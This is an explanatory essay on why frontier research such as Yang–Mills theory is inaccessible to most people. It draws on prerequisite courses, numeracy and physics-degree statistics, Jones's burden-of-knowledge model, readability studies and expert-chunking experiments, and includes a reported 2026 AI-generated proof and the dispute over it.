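# Why the frontier of specialist knowledge is out of reach for most people, and what that implies for human limits on understanding

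## How far is research from what most people can follow?

Specialist knowledge is knowledge that people ordinarily gain only through years of training in one field. The frontier of a field is the set of results and open problems its researchers are working on now. Most people cannot read current research in physics and mathematics, and most physicists and mathematicians cannot read much of it outside their own specialty. Economists have asked why reaching the frontier takes ever more training, psychologists have asked how that training changes the learner, and philosophers have asked how anyone can reasonably believe results they cannot judge. An older philosophical question is whether some truths are beyond every human mind. This question took on practical importance in 2026, when AI systems produced long mathematical proofs that experts could certify but did not fully understand.

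Yang–Mills theory is a convenient example for measuring how far research is from what most people can follow. Physicists have used it for half a century as part of their standard account of particles and forces, yet very few people could read a paper about it, though how few depends on what counts as reading.

### Five grades of grasp

A person can understand a theory to several degrees, and "inaccessible" means something different at each. The lowest degree is the gist, which is roughly what the theory is about and why anyone cares. A reader can get that from a good newspaper article in ten minutes. If the public lacks the gist of a theory, it is probably because nobody has written that article.

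Learning to talk competently with specialists takes longer. Sociologists of science call this ability interactional expertise. People who have it use the specialists' words correctly, know what they disagree about and can keep up a conversation with them without being able to do their work. People who lack it usually do so because they haven't spent time with the specialists.

Following an argument means seeing why each step holds and what the steps are for. To do this with a research paper, a reader needs the material from many earlier courses. A considerate writer can explain a little of that material, but teaching all of it would take many books.

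People usually check that a result is correct by following the argument for it, but they don't have to. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, and in November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026), first published in *The Economist*, the physicists had compared the problem with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The committee members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the other version, which was 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. People in their position could check the result even though they could not follow a good part of the proof.

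Even the full sequence of courses may not be enough to contribute to research, which means adding something that specialists accept as new. Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Census of Physics*, traced the publications of some 136,000 physicists and found that in high energy, nuclear and condensed matter physics, over 90% had written their first paper in the subfield with someone who had already published there. This may be partly because young researchers need access to large facilities. Still, a person who had learned everything in the textbooks alone would lack the established co-author that nearly all of these physicists had at the start.

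### What Yang–Mills theory is

In physics, a field is a quantity that has a value at every point in space and at every moment, just as temperature does in a room. The electric and magnetic fields are the best-known examples. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell wrote equations for how these fields change and spread. He found that waves in them travel at the speed of light and concluded that light is such a wave.

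In Maxwell's theory, physicists calculate electric and magnetic fields from another quantity, the potential. They can change the potential from place to place, by a certain rule, without changing anything an instrument could measure. They call this freedom a gauge symmetry. The allowed changes combine like turns of a dial, where 30 degrees followed by 50 gives the same result as 50 followed by 30. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group, and they call this one U(1).

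In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills replaced the dial with a richer group, in which the order of operations matters. You can see the effect with a book. If you tip it backwards and then give it a quarter turn to the left, it ends up in a different position than if you turn it first and then tip it.

*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (2000), by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, describes the subject for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which has offered a million dollars for the solution of an open problem in it. The paper gives the electromagnetic field as F = dA, where A is the potential and d is a kind of derivative, and the Yang–Mills field as F = dA + A∧A. The formulas differ by only one term, which multiplies the potential by itself. Physically, this term makes the field act on itself. Two beams of light cross without disturbing each other, but two Yang–Mills waves generally disturb each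 other when they cross. The equations are therefore nonlinear, meaning that two solutions can't simply be added to make a third, and physicists know only a few exact solutions.

With the right choice of group, theories of this type describe three of the four known forces. The group SU(3) gives the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. The combination SU(2) × U(1) gives electromagnetism and the weak force, which causes certain kinds of radioactivity. The very short range of the strong and weak forces was at first a serious obstacle. Before quantum mechanics is taken into account, Yang–Mills waves have no mass and travel at the speed of light, and massless waves go with long-range forces.

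For the weak force physicists got round this by adding a further field, the Higgs field. For the strong force they added nothing of the kind. They discovered instead that the quantum version of the theory resembles the classical version only at short distances, a property they named asymptotic freedom, and they came to believe that it has a mass gap. This is a smallest energy Δ, greater than zero, such that any disturbance of empty space costs at least Δ. Jaffe and Witten give one consequence as an inequality:

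|⟨Ω, O(x)O(y)Ω⟩| ≤ exp(−C|x − y|)

Ω stands for empty space and O for a measurable quantity that averages zero there. The left side measures how closely the values of O at two points, x and y, are correlated. C is any positive constant smaller than Δ, and the inequality holds once the points are far enough apart. Each further unit of distance shrinks the upper limit by the same factor, so influences die away quickly, as expected for a short-range force.

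Experiments and computer simulations support this picture, and physicists trusted the theory with good reason. But when Jaffe and Witten wrote, nobody had a proof, or even a mathematically complete example or precise definition of a quantum gauge theory in four dimensions.

### The courses in between

A page or two of such description gives a reader the gist, but following a research paper on the subject takes roughly eight courses or groups of courses. Their order is fairly fixed because most of them build on earlier ones. This table shows the usual stages for a physics student, which are approximate and vary between universities by a year or so in either direction.

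| Subject | What it supplies for Yang–Mills theory | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Working with symbols and equations | Secondary school |
| Calculus | Rates of change and continuous sums, which appear in every field equation | End of school to second year of university |
| Linear algebra | Vectors, matrices and spaces of many dimensions | First or second year |
| Classical mechanics | The Lagrangian, a single formula from which a theory's equations follow | First to third year |
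| Electromagnetism | Maxwell's equations, the potential and the simplest gauge symmetry | Second or third year |
| Quantum mechanics | Measurable quantities as operators, and the energies a system can have | Second to fourth year |
| Group theory | What SU(2) and SU(3) are and how they act on fields | Third year to early graduate study |
| Quantum field theory | Fields as quantum objects, renormalisation, asymptotic freedom | Fourth year to second year of graduate study |

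A student who starts algebra at about twelve and studies without a break reaches the end of the table about ten years later and can then begin reading the physics. The existence problem requires more, because Jaffe and Witten also use functional analysis and the theory of measures on infinite-dimensional spaces, which many physics degrees leave out.

Students need the courses to understand the single sentence that states the problem. The problem is to prove that "for any compact simple gauge group G" there exists on R⁴ "a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory" with a mass gap. The original sentence has about two dozen words and symbols, and ten of its terms need earlier study. "Group", "compact" and "simple" come from group theory and related mathematics. A student meets "gauge" in electromagnetism, R⁴ (a space of four dimensions) in linear algebra, and "quantum" in quantum mechanics. The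 other four terms, "Yang–Mills theory", "mass gap", "non-trivial" and "exists", are not covered until quantum field theory.

Some of the ten are easy to miss. A newcomer knows that he doesn't know what a gauge group is, but "simple", "non-trivial" and "exists" look like plain English. A simple group is one that does not break up into smaller groups in a certain way, and it can be enormously complicated. A non-trivial theory is one whose particles affect each other. For existence, Jaffe and Witten require axioms at least as strong as those in two works they cite, and a footnote in the Clay Mathematics Institute's published version excludes "weak-existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory.

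That footnote became the centre of a dispute in November 2026. Mint had reported that OpenAI's model cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles, but Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the model had proved exactly the kind of existence that the footnote excludes. A person with only the gist cannot judge this objection and, without the courses, would probably not see that the word "exists" left room for one.

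### How many people stand where

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests samples of adults aged 16 to 65 on the mathematics of daily life and work. According to OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 12.2% of adults in the participating member countries reached Level 4 in numeracy and 1.7% reached Level 5, the highest. People at Level 4 can solve multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings, sometimes with fairly formal procedures. People at Level 5 can reason about complex and formal mathematical information and judge whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim. OECD's *Adult numeracy skills* reports that adults at these two levels can work with rates and ratios, read complex graphs and assess statistical claims critically. A quarter of adults scored at Level 1 or below, where people can manage strategies of one or two steps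 at most.

None of these descriptions mentions calculus. Even the top 1.7% have shown only that they are well prepared for the early steps toward Yang–Mills theory. But the survey is evidence of what adults can do now, not of how many could learn the theory. A forty-year-old who passed calculus at nineteen and never used it again might well score at Level 3. The share of adults at the top two levels also ranges from 2% in Chile to 31% in Finland, which makes it hard to treat the average as a fixed fact about adult minds.

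Few people complete the training for research. US institutions awarded 2,067 physics doctorates in the academic year 2024–25, according to *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025* (Mulvey 2026), a report for the American Institute of Physics. That is the highest number on record, and about six for every million people in the country. The same institutions awarded 8,108 bachelor's degrees in physics that year, and 3,364 students were in their first year of graduate study the following autumn. These numbers can't be used to calculate a drop-out rate, because they describe different cohorts and because non-US citizens, many of whom presumably took their first degrees abroad, earned 45% of the doctorates.

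Most of those doctorates are in some other kind of physics. Battiston and colleagues began with about 3.2 million papers in 294 physics journals and used citation patterns to find another 4.5 million that belonged with them. They sorted as many papers as they could into nine subfields and kept every author with at least five sorted papers between 1985 and 2015. Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, was the largest subfield, with more than 62,000 people. High energy physics, which covers elementary particles and fields, including Yang–Mills theory, had about 33,000. The smallest, plasma physics, had under 11,000.

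The 33,000 are about one in 240,000 of the world's eight billion people. Even that overstates how many can follow this research, because the count covers thirty years of careers and includes the large experimental teams at the particle collider in Geneva, many of whose members have no reason to read about the mathematical existence of quantum fields. Far fewer people can contribute to the existence problem. The AI proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban, later of Rutgers University, did in the 1980s. In the article Mint carried, Witten says that ten people like Balaban would have settled the problem by the 1990s, though he is guessing.

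### Specialists outside their specialty

Professional researchers meet the same barrier outside their own area. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that most of the audience at an average mathematics colloquium, a talk for a whole department, gets little of value from it, and that listeners may get lost in the first five minutes and sit in silence for the other fifty-five. He thought mathematicians give up on the basic concepts even of neighbouring subfields unless they learned them as graduate students. Within a subfield, by contrast, he wrote that one specialist can often explain a major new theorem to another in minutes, and that members can read the resulting paper of 15 or 20 pages in hours or perhaps days.

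Everyone in that audience has a doctorate in mathematics or is working towards one, so a general lack of mathematical training cannot explain the difficulty. Thurston attributed much of it to language. As one example, he listed ways of thinking about the derivative, the central idea of calculus. The early entries include the slope of a tangent line and the speed of a moving thing, which a first-year student knows. Number 37 defines the derivative using cotangent bundles and the "connection form" of a flat connection. Jaffe and Witten also call the potential A in Yang–Mills theory a connection. Someone could use derivatives competently for a whole career and not recognise this definition of one.

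Thurston, however, was reporting his own experience of mathematicians. The evidence about physicists is patchier. Sabine Hossenfelder (2019), in *You will probably not understand this*, describes a physicist who tried to make sense of a senior colleague's papers and got aggressive replies to her questions. She also describes well-known physicists who have spent decades building private frameworks and vocabularies that nobody else can read. These are anecdotes about readers who already work in or near the same field, so they point to bad explanation more than to missing courses. *myPhysmatics* (2025) makes a harsher charge, that scientific groups use jargon to keep one another out. It recalls that some young followers of the Soviet physicist Lev Landau used to dismiss a rival school's mathematical papers as "a disordered set of formulas". If this recollection, also one person's, is fair, part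 of the apparent inability to read another group's work is unwillingness.

According to *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), theoretical and experimental physicists deal with each other through a third group, the phenomenologists, who turn theories into testable hypotheses and turn the findings back into theory. Physicists would have less need for these intermediaries if the two sides could easily read each other's papers.

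However, most physicists work in more than one subfield. Battiston and colleagues report that 63% are active in two or more of the nine subfields, and they call the highly specialised physicist an exception. Their test for being active was strict. Stephen Hawking had 23 papers in high energy physics in their data, but they did not count him as active in it because those papers were too small a share of his output.

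Publishing in more than one subfield doesn't mean that a physicist can read most of what other physicists write. Each of the nine subfields is very broad, and a member of a team can publish in a second one without following every part of the joint paper. Physicists also tend to move between neighbouring subfields, such as high energy, nuclear and astrophysics, and seldom between distant ones. In high energy physics, 34% of physicists work in no other subfield, compared with under 10% in six of the nine. Battiston and colleagues suggest that the large, long-term projects of such subfields put a greater burden on their members and limit their ability to explore elsewhere. Physicists who enter a new subfield usually have help, since on average 82% wrote their first paper in a subfield with someone who had published there before. They may also need time, since those who published in astrophysics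 or interdisciplinary physics first did so, on average, six to seven years into their careers.

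## Why does the distance grow?

A physics student in Maxwell's day had fewer subjects to learn than one who wants to read about Yang–Mills theory now, because nobody had yet discovered quantum mechanics or quantum field theory. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) modelled the burden of knowledge, which is the growth in what a newcomer must learn before adding anything new to a field. He used it to explain why inventors and researchers train for longer yet specialise more narrowly.

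### The burden of knowledge

Jones notes that people are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate. A physicist can't leave her children the ability to do physics the way a factory owner can leave hers a factory. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones points out that anyone who wants to do the same must first climb up their backs. Researchers keep adding to what there is to learn, so each generation has further to climb.

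In the model, the knowledge behind a technology forms a circle. For aeroplanes, one stretch of the circle might be fluid mechanics and another materials science. The depth of knowledge, D, is the total amount to learn around the circle, and a future inventor chooses what fraction of it, b, to master. The cost of that education is

E = (b × D)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how fast the cost rises with the amount of learning. Broader knowledge gives an inventor more ideas, but it costs more to acquire. Depth grows in proportion to X^δ, where X is the productivity of the economy and δ sets how much each advance adds to the next generation's studies.

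As the economy grows, inventions earn more, so each generation has a reason to spend more on education. In steady growth, this spending rises at the same rate as X, so when X doubles, inventors spend twice as much on education. In the simplest case, where ε = 1, they can still master the same fraction of the circle as their predecessors if depth has also doubled, but only half that fraction if depth has quadrupled. An invention in the model needs knowledge from all round the circle, so an inventor who can master only half as much of it needs a partner for work that one person could once do alone. In general, inventors become more specialised from one generation to the next if δ is greater than 1/ε.

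Jones uses the microprocessor as a real example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world at the time who did.

The model also predicts that inventors in deep fields train for about as long as those in other fields, even though they have more to learn. People choose their field, and in the model they move away from crowded or difficult fields until a career in any of them pays equally well. It is then worth spending the same amount on education in each field. Because inventors in deep fields don't train for longer, they master a smaller part of their subject and rely on larger teams.

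### What patents and prizes show

To test these predictions, Jones used 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 categories of technology. He also found the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors on a public website. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he calculated how often inventors who worked alone switched to a different class of technology for their next patent. The probability of switching fell by about 6% per decade.

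The comparison between fields matched the model's predictions. In 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology, inventors got their first patent at 29 on average. Average team sizes differed far more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones also counted the earlier patents that each new patent cited, directly or through a chain of citations. Patents with more of these predecessors had larger teams, and solo inventors who held them were less likely to change field.

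Longer training and narrower expertise could each have many causes, but it is harder to explain why they increased together. People who study longer should know more subjects, unless each subject has more to learn. This is Jones's best argument, although his evidence on age is weaker than his evidence on teams. He had birth dates for only 7.5% of American inventors, all of whom had patented at least once without first signing the rights over to an employer or anyone else.

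Economists had another explanation for why research was getting less productive, called "fishing out". On this view, researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next idea would be harder to find even for someone who knew everything. In Jones's equations, fishing out and the burden of knowledge affect economic growth in much the same way, so economists can't use growth figures to distinguish them. The patents are more useful for this, because fishing out alone gives inventors no obvious reason to specialise.

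Most patents are for modest inventions, but *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005) examined major achievements. Among 544 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors drawn from histories of technology, the average age at the time of the achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population could easily contribute to this rise. If a country has more fifty-year-old scientists than before, more of its discoveries will come from fifty-year-olds, even if research itself has not changed. Baseball's most valuable players and the breakers of athletics records showed no similar rise in age, but athletes peak so young that an ageing population would hardly affect them.

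Jones used census data to estimate how likely people of each age were to make a great discovery, adjusting for how many Americans were that age. He found that the age at which great innovators became productive rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, with a standard error of around three years. Their output after middle age did not rise to compensate, and he estimated that an innovator's lifetime potential fell by 30% as a result.

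The delay could have causes other than the burden of knowledge. The age at which Nobel laureates finished their highest degree rose by about four years over the century, which accounts for only half of the delay. Jones suggests that later training, such as postdoctoral work, may explain part of the rest. He also considers whether universities now make students spend more time on teaching, or whether young scientists need longer to build the reputation that wins grants. He notes, against the grant explanation, that prize-winning economists, who seldom need large grants, have also got older.

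Jones shows that people don't necessarily study for longer when education becomes more useful. If every year of education becomes twice as useful, another year of study is worth twice as much, but so is the year of research that the student gives up for it.

*The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), a critical review that has not been peer-reviewed, questions how Jones measured great invention, whether other causes could produce the same trend, and how far his findings apply beyond his samples. It accepts the burden of knowledge as a partial explanation. That seems fair, since no experiment can isolate the effect of growing knowledge over the twentieth century.

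### When physicists got younger

A steady rise in age is weak evidence for any one cause, because many other things also changed steadily over the century. Physics provides a better test. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) determined the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates in three sciences did their prize-winning work. The average age rose in all three sciences.

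| Field | Mean age, work before 1905 | Mean age, work after 1985 | Mean age, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 37.2 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 40.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 39.9 |

The ages seem reliable, since a separate compilation, *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* (2019), gives averages for the whole period within two years of them. The figure of 50.3 for recent physics is less certain because it has a standard error of more than three years and covers only prizes up to 2008. Laureates wait about 17 years on average for the prize, so by then the Nobel committee had probably not yet recognized much of the important work done after 1985.

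In physics, however, the age at which laureates did their prize-winning work fell before it rose. Before 1905, 60% had done that work by the age of 40. The share climbed to 78% in 1934 and then fell to 19% by 2000. The share who did it by 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he worked out the first full version of quantum mechanics in 1925, and Jones and Weinberg remark that he did not seem especially young for an important physicist of the time. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable period of early achievement.

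This fits the model if the burden of knowledge fell in physics during those years. Jones had allowed for this in the 2005 version of *The Burden of Knowledge*. He left open whether δ was positive or negative, because new ideas may replace or simplify old ones, which would make D shrink as technology advances. But a theory in which the burden can rise or fall will fit any pattern of ages unless someone measures the burden separately.

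Jones and Weinberg tried to use citations to measure how much researchers needed older work. They took the hundred most-cited papers of each year in each field and compared the age of the works cited in them with the age of those cited in other sciences. Researchers who mostly cite recent papers presumably have less need of older ones. In physics, the preference for recent work peaked in 1935, close to the peak of youthful achievement. Established physicists also turned to newer papers during their careers, so the change was not simply due to young people entering the field. In a 2011 article from the Kellogg School of Management, Weinberg explained that older scientists would have had no advantage in such a period.

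A temporary shift toward theory may also explain part of the rise and fall in youthful achievement in physics. Theorists did their prize-winning work 4.4 years earlier than experimenters on average, and the theoretical share of physics prizes peaked at 46% in 1933. The shift cannot be the whole explanation, because the same rise and fall appears among theorists alone and among experimenters alone. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified the cause.

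The history of quantum mechanics suggests how a new theory can make old learning unnecessary. Before 1925, physicists pictured an atom's electrons as moving in orbits and used extra rules to pick out which orbits were possible. For anything more complicated than hydrogen, they borrowed elaborate methods from astronomy, but they still got the wrong answer for helium, the next simplest atom. Heisenberg dropped the orbits and calculated directly with measurable quantities, such as the frequency and brightness of the light an atom gives off. A student who started in 1926 could skip most of the orbit calculations, and a professor who had spent ten years on them had little head start.

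Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. But his generation still needed some of the older physics. Jones notes that Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum mechanics, built on Hamiltonian mechanics, a nineteenth-century reworking of Newton's laws. Students still learn classical mechanics and electromagnetism before quantum mechanics. The quantum revolution made the most recent physics obsolete but left most of the foundations in place, and physicists spent the rest of the century adding new knowledge.

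### Harder prose

Even for someone with the right training, the writing itself can be an obstacle. *The growing inaccessibility of science* (Hayes, 1992) was an early measure of how much harder scientific vocabulary had become for non-specialists, though it used a limited set of texts. A much larger study, *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray et al., 2017), analysed 709,577 abstracts (the summaries at the start of papers) from 123 journals between 1881 and 2015. Most of the journals were in biology and medicine, with some general ones such as *Nature*, so the results are weak evidence about specialist journals in physics or mathematics.

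They used two standard formulas. One of them, the New Dale–Chall formula, combines sentence length with the percentage of words that are missing from a list of common ones. The other, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A score of 100 suits a child of ten or eleven, and scores from 0 to 30 suit university graduates. Scores fell by 0.19 points a year, or about ten points between 1960 and 2015. The correlation between the year and that year's average score was very strong, at −0.93, although averages hide the large differences between abstracts from the same year. The share of abstracts that scored below 0, which is harder than the graduate level, rose from 14% to 22% over the same period. Only two of the 123 journals clearly became easier to read.

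Papers with more authors were harder to read, but readability also declined among papers with any given number of authors. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues also listed 2,138 words that scientists use often but that belong to no particular subject, such as "furthermore" and "novel", and found that these words had become steadily more common. Scientists need names for new discoveries, but they don't need "novel" where "new" would do, so part of the decline comes from a habit of style they could drop rather than from the burden of knowledge.

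Readability formulas do not measure how complex the ideas are or how coherent the argument is. The sentence "Let G be a compact simple group" has seven words and nine syllables. Its Flesch score is 91, close to the level for a ten-year-old, but a reader needs university mathematics to understand it. The formulas can therefore show that scientific prose has become clumsier, but a good score does not mean an outsider could follow the text.

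### Compression

Scientists can also make old knowledge quicker to learn through better notation, better textbooks, and sometimes a theory that joins several subjects into one. Maxwell's equations are a good example of both better notation and unification.

In 1865 Maxwell set out his theory as twenty equations in twenty unknowns. One reason for the number is that he wrote a separate equation for each of the three directions in space. The law that a changing magnetic field B produces an electric field E, for example, takes three equations when written in this way. In modern symbols the first is

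∂E_z/∂y − ∂E_y/∂z = −∂B_x/∂t

and the other two look the same with the directions swapped round. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English engineer, used vectors, which treat the three directions together. The three equations became one:

∇ × E = −∂B/∂t

Heaviside needed only four equations for the core of Maxwell's theory. Some of the reduction from Maxwell's twenty was only a change in what the list included, because Heaviside removed the potentials and Maxwell had counted laws about particular materials, such as Ohm's law for electrical resistance, which physicists now state separately.

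The notation that Jaffe and Witten use, in which F = dA, shortens the theory again. F contains both the electric and magnetic fields. Heaviside's equation above and the rule that magnetic field lines never end combine into dF = 0. A physicist who starts from the potential A doesn't have to assume this equation, because applying d twice always gives zero, so dF = d(dA) = 0. The other two equations likewise combine into one equation that relates F to electric charges and currents.

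Unification probably saved students more work than notation did. Before Maxwell, electricity and magnetism had partly separate laws, and light was a different subject. Once physicists knew that light was an electromagnetic wave, they could derive the laws of reflection and refraction from the equations for electricity and magnetism, so a student who knows those equations has less to memorise.

However, only a reader who has learned what d and F mean can use the shorter equation dF = 0, and learning that takes longer than learning the vectors in Heaviside's version. Universities therefore usually teach the four vector equations first. The extra study helps students who go on to Yang–Mills theory, which uses the same notation, but students who stop earlier get little from it. A newspaper reader would recognize fewer symbols on a page of a modern paper than on a page of Maxwell's. Compression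 can therefore bring the frontier closer for people in training while leaving it just as far away for everyone else.

### Research debt

Researchers often leave the work of compression undone. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research debt*, an essay in the online journal *Distill*, compare learning a field to climbing a mountain. Each person who reaches the top adds a few stones, so the next climb is a little longer. Olah and Carter call the mountain a debt, though researchers tend to be proud of the climb and see its difficulty as a sign of progress. The comparison is with technical debt, which programmers take on when they write software quickly and leave problems to fix later. Researchers run up a similar debt when they publish a result with a poor explanation or awkward notation and nobody comes back to improve it.

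The distance grows because a writer explains a result once, while every reader has to understand it separately. Suppose a mathematician could save each reader five hours by spending forty hours rewriting a paper. Eight readers would together save as much time as the mathematician spent, and with a thousand readers the field would save nearly 5,000 hours overall. But the mathematician would do all the extra work for the readers' benefit. If hiring committees count new results and give little credit for clear explanations of old ones, the paper will probably stay as it is.

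Olah and Carter believe that good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make reaching the frontier "massively easier", but they argue from experience and don't measure how much of the difficulty is avoidable. A 1994 study by James Hartley, cited by Plavén-Sigray and colleagues, offers a little experimental support. Academics in the study understood scientific abstracts better after he rewrote them to be more readable. But an abstract is only about a paragraph long, and better wording can't replace several years of studying mathematics.

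The debt is probably smallest in the early courses and largest near the frontier. Generations of teachers have looked for better ways to explain calculus, and students still need a year or more to learn it. A recent theorem may have only one written explanation, which the person who proved it wrote for the few colleagues who already know the background. Better writing would therefore probably help a newcomer to the research literature more than a first-year student, who already has good textbooks.

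Better teaching would also change the predictions of the burden-of-knowledge model, since the time needed to reach the frontier depends on how fast people learn as well as on how much there is to learn. Jones thought that education could in principle improve faster than knowledge grows, but he suspected that human physiology limits how fast anyone can learn.

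## What does training change in a learner's mind?

Learning is limited by working memory, which is what a person can keep in mind and use at one moment, because it has room for only a handful of items. Most people would strain to write down the digits 314159265 after reading them once, but anyone who knows how π begins has only one thing to remember. Psychologists call a familiar pattern that a trained mind handles as one item a chunk. Training in a subject gives people chunks, so that each item stands for more, but it doesn't seem to give them room for many more items.

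### Chess players and the random board

The best-known evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players, and perhaps fewer. But after looking at a position for five seconds, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly on an empty board. Chase and Simon repeated this memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner in *Perception in Chess* (1973).

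| Player | Middle game, 24–26 pieces | Endgame, 12–15 pieces | Positions from a puzzle book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | About 16 correct | About 8 correct | 81% correct |
| Good amateur | About 8 | About 7 | 49% |
| Beginner | About 4 | About 4 | 33% |

Chase and Simon added the puzzle positions after the master complained that some of the other positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. He did better on positions more like those he knew.

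They also took real positions and moved the pieces to random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered fewer pieces than the beginner had remembered from real games. If the master simply had a better memory, he should have done better on these boards too. He had instead learned how pieces tend to stand together in real games.

Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master can hold only about five chunks but remembers 20 or more pieces, each chunk must contain four or five. To find the chunks, they filmed the players and timed the gaps between placing pieces. They counted pieces placed within two seconds of each other as one chunk and took a longer pause to mean the player was retrieving another. In their account, short-term memory (their name for this small store) holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term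 memory. Later estimates of how many chunks a master has stored reach about 50,000, though critics think that number is too high.

A single master is a very small sample, but he performed much as de Groot's players had. However, the finding that experts lose their whole advantage on random positions needed correcting. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the available studies in 1996 and found that experts remember random positions slightly better than novices do. This is probably because a few small familiar patterns survive the scrambling by chance, and experts notice them. The correction therefore supports the idea of chunks.

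### Sorting problems by principle

Physicists' chunks are harder to observe than a cluster of chess pieces. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) looked for them by giving 24 textbook problems on cards to each of eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper.

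The undergraduates and the doctoral students both sorted the physics problems into between eight and nine piles on average, and both made nearly the same piles when asked to sort them again. But the undergraduates made piles for things that rotate and for blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students made piles for conservation of energy and Newton's second law, so two problems in a doctoral student's pile might have no objects in common. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds a problem compared with 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that they had to process each problem more deeply to find the principle.

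For a second test, the researchers wrote problems whose appearance did not indicate the principle needed to solve them. In one pair, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that passes over a pulley to a lighter block. The two problems are identical except that one asks for the tension in the rope and the other asks how fast he is moving when he lands. A physics professor put them in different piles, but a student who had taken one mechanics course put both in a pile he described as "always a block of some mass hanging down". He also put two problems under conservation of energy because their stories mentioned energy, although the solutions depended mainly on momentum. A fourth-year physics student was somewhere in between. He recognised force problems as a type but made separate piles for those with springs, pulleys and inclined planes.

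Sorting by principle matters because a principle comes with a method. Someone who recognises the landing-speed problem as an energy problem knows to compare the energy at the start with the energy at the end, and can ignore everything in between. Knowing only that the problem involves a pulley is not enough to choose a method. When Chi and colleagues asked two experts and two novices to say all they could about inclined planes, the experts named laws and the conditions for using them, while the novices mostly listed quantities to find, such as the mass of the block or the angle of the slope.

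These studies were small, and some of the comparisons rest on one or two people. Mason and Singh later gave similar tasks to far more students. *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* compared three introductory classes of over a hundred students each with physics graduate students. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* reported findings that contrast with those of 1981. The difference between beginners and experts may therefore be less sharp than the results from the original sixteen people suggested.

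### Two readers of one line

Another problem in the 1981 experiments concerned a block of mass M that falls from a height X onto a spring. The question was how far it compresses the spring. One of the experts, a physicist who had often taught mechanics, paused after reading the opening phrase about a block dropped from a height and already suspected that this was an energy problem. Across all the problems, she had a first idea of the principle after reading about a fifth of the text. Her plan was to set the block's energy at the top equal to the energy of the compressed spring. Written out in full, that is

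Mg(X + x) = ½kx²

where g is the strength of gravity, k is the stiffness of the spring and x is the distance it is compressed.

A novice has to read this line one symbol at a time. M is the mass, g has to do with gravity, and they are multiplied together. The bracket adds two lengths, and he has to work out why it includes the compression as well as the height. The half, the stiffness and the square that follow have no obvious purpose to him. The line has a dozen marks, and he may well have forgotten the bracket by the end.

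A physicist reads the equation as two chunks, the energy the block loses by falling and the energy the spring stores. She takes the equals sign to mean that all of the first has turned into the second. She doesn't need to memorise the symbols because she can reconstruct them from the idea. If a printer left out the exponent 2, she would probably notice at once, since ½kx isn't an energy.

A novice can know every formula involved and still go wrong. The novice in the experiment, who had passed a college mechanics course, remembered that gravity pulls on the block with a force Mg and that a spring pushes back with a force kx. Both were forces, so he planned to set them equal. If a one-kilogram block falls 75 centimetres onto a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and g is taken as 10, his plan gives a compression of 10 centimetres. That is where the block would finally come to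 rest on the spring, however far it fell. The correct answer, the maximum compression, is 50 centimetres.

A specialist reads the Yang–Mills formula F = dA + A∧A as the formula for electromagnetism plus a term that makes the field act on itself. That leaves most of her working memory free to follow how a paper uses F, while a newcomer is still working out what ∧ means. None of these experiments tested people on research papers, so applying their results to the frontier is an inference, though it seems unlikely that anyone could keep track of a long argument while decoding each symbol separately.

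### Beliefs that get in the way

A newcomer to chess has little to unlearn, but everyone starts physics with beliefs about motion from years of pushing and lifting things. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) argued in *Force Concept Inventory* that these commonsense beliefs conflict with Newton's in most respects and that conventional teaching hardly changes them. Their inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers are ones that students find tempting.

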